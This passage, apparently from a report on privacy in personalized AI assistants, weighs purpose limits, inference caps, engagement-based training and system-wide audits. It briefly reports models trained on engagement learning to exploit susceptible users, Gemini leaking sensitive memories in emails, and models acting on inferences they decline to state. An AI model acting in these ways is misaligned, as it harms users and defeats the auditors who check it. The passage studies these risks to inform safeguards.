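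The actual loss of usefulness may be larger than the test measured, because the test counted only needs stated outright in the user's memory. For example, an assistant would have lost no points if it stopped requesting a refrigerator for a diabetic's medicine. The assistant can avoid this loss by being discreet, for instance by asking whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine.

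#### Barring a trait from other purposes

A purpose limit allows a company to use an inference for one task but not for another. For example, a company could estimate users' ages to protect children but not to choose advertisements. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users are children. If the estimate is right 95% of the time for both children and adults, the company would miss 5 children and wrongly restrict 45 adults. If a cap reduced accuracy to 80%, it would miss 20 children and wrongly restrict 180 adults. A purpose limit would avoid these extra errors because it wouldn't make the estimate less accurate. Checking everyone's identity documents would avoid the guesswork, but the company would collect even more personal data.

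Purpose limits match what people say they want. Monteiro and colleagues found that users' comfort depended partly on whether the system used information for the reason they had shared it. One participant had asked ChatGPT to suggest ideas for an acting course for business students, and objected when the researchers' tool inferred an interest in acting. Another used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

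Participants were least comfortable with inferences about relationships and most comfortable with those about interests. When the AI company would use the inferences, average comfort was 3.11 out of 5 for relationships and 4.17 for interests. But opinions varied so much within each category that banning a whole category would block many inferences people accept. Monteiro and colleagues suggest restricting some categories by default and letting users lift the restrictions.

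Users would lose very little from some restrictions. Participants rated 23 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate as not useful for the system to know. They were also more comfortable with intrusive inferences they expected (an average rating of 3.17) than with intrusive ones that surprised them (1.74). Explaining what an assistant can infer might therefore reduce discomfort without limiting the assistant, though it wouldn't make exploitation less likely.

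A limit on what an inference may be used for is hard to enforce inside a language model, because any information in the model's context can affect any part of its reply. A company could keep a user's estimated age, for example, in a separate program that only switches safeguards on or off. Auditors could then change the estimated age of a test account and check whether the assistant's product recommendations change.

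### Limiting what training rewards

A rule against rewarding engagement or approval would change the assistant's objective, U in the earlier formula, but not its knowledge of the user. It would remove the incentive under which models learned to exploit susceptible simulated users, without making a tutor worse at spotting a pupil's mistake.

If developers limited training on user feedback, they would lose some useful information, since a thumbs-down may mean that an explanation was confusing or that a program didn't run. But they could probably do without some signs of approval, since rewarding heart emojis made Meta's chatbot less helpful.

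A rule against training on engagement would be easy to undermine, because a company could still release whichever version people used most. A compromise would be to ask users for a rating some time after the conversation. A customer who believes a ticket is booked may click thumbs-up immediately, but won't after reaching the airport and finding no reservation. Fewer people would respond, and training would have to wait for the ratings.

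### Keeping profiles from advertisers and other companies

People are much less willing to let outsiders use inferences about them than to let the AI company do so. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, ChatGPT users rated their comfort with third-party tools that take actions for them at an average of 2.34 out of 5, even lower than their comfort with advertisers. Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy gave the AI company an average of 3.56. Participants said they had chosen to deal with that company and got something in return. Some feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health condition.

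The sample was small and entirely American. The study also paired each recipient with a particular use, so it can't show whether people objected to advertisers having the information or to receiving targeted ads.

An assistant that sends messages can reveal a user's profile even if the company never sells it. Jarin and colleagues tested whether Gemini could leak memories through emails to another person. In 31.9% of cases, Gemini revealed the attribute being tested, although the conversation itself had not supplied it. It revealed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a miscarriage and a user's immigration status. The researchers designed the test to show that such leaks were possible, so it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

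Advertising can reveal a user's traits to an advertiser even when no data is shared. If an AI company shows a lender's ad only to users who seem to be in debt, the lender never sees a profile but can assume that anyone who arrives through the ad probably needs money. An effective limit would therefore have to cover which traits a company may use to choose an audience, as well as what data it may share.

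This would reduce advertising income, and the company might charge users more or offer less for free. A complete ban on sharing would also prevent useful actions, such as telling a restaurant about an allergy so it can prepare a safe meal. Some participants wanted to approve every action an outside tool took, which would give them control but could become exhausting if an assistant handled dozens of small tasks a day.

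### Testing the whole system

Separate limits can each appear to work while the product as a whole still exposes people's private information. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) describes four ways this can happen. A system may retrieve private data it doesn't need, infer a sensitive fact, reveal the fact through its recommendations and actions, or reveal something only through a combination of information. For example, a calendar entry, an old conversation and a few recommendations might each seem harmless but together show that someone is receiving medical treatment.

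One proposal would have auditors follow a user through many interactions, trace which components receive personal data, and test what outsiders could infer from the system's behavior. A claim that a model hasn't memorized anyone's data is therefore much narrower than a claim that the product protects its users' privacy. Auditors should also measure usefulness, because a system that accessed and inferred nothing would be private but couldn't personalize.

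Salha-Galvan and Xu's argument includes no measurements, but experiments by Kaneko and colleagues support the case for testing over time. When they removed an assistant's mentions of an attribute for ten sessions, users disclosed less about it afterwards. The reduction was about twice as large as they would have predicted from the effects of single replies, because each mention also made later mentions more likely. An audit that examined one reply at a time would have missed about half of the effect. The main drawback of a fuller audit is that companies would have to let outsiders inspect their internal systems and, in some cases, sensitive conversations.

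### Would a cap on ability hold?

A cap on ability is hard to maintain because inference about people uses ordinary knowledge. A model can infer why someone buys insulin from the fact that insulin treats diabetes, and a medical assistant needs that fact. Developers can train a model not to state its conclusion, but it may still act on it, as with the commercial models that refused to discuss users' demographics.

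Even if a cap worked, it would achieve less because anyone can download and run open-weight models. On a set of real Reddit comments, Yan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B guessed 61.4% of attributes correctly without any defense, compared with 78.6% for GPT-4o. The percentages suggest this test had only about 70 items, but the gap was a similar 14 percentage points on the larger set of invented comments. If developers had held GPT-4o to 60%, a stalker or fraudster could have done slightly better with the free model. Further training can remove a downloaded model's refusals, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

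A cap on use is less vulnerable to this problem, because a downloaded model doesn't come with years of somebody's conversations. The companies that hold those conversations remain the main parties that can exploit them, and a regulator can identify them. A cap on use also leaves the tutor, the accessibility tool and the age estimate as accurate as before. But it wouldn't stop criminals, who ignore such rules and can use open models on public posts. Protecting stored data and revealing less in public posts would help more against criminals than either kind of cap.

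Outsiders can test a model's ability to infer people's desires and weaknesses more easily than they can check how a company uses those inferences. They can test ability by giving each model the same messages and scoring its guesses. Checking use requires access to the company's systems, or at least many test accounts with different profiles. A company that broke a limit on use only for a small group of vulnerable users could escape notice if the test accounts didn't resemble those users.

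Limiting inference makes more sense for a single product with a narrow purpose than for a general model. A railway's booking assistant needs travel dates, destinations and perhaps any request for a wheelchair space. Another program could remove signs of mood or money trouble from each message before the assistant processed it, and most passengers would notice no difference. The railway would still need another way to respond to the rare passenger who writes in distress.
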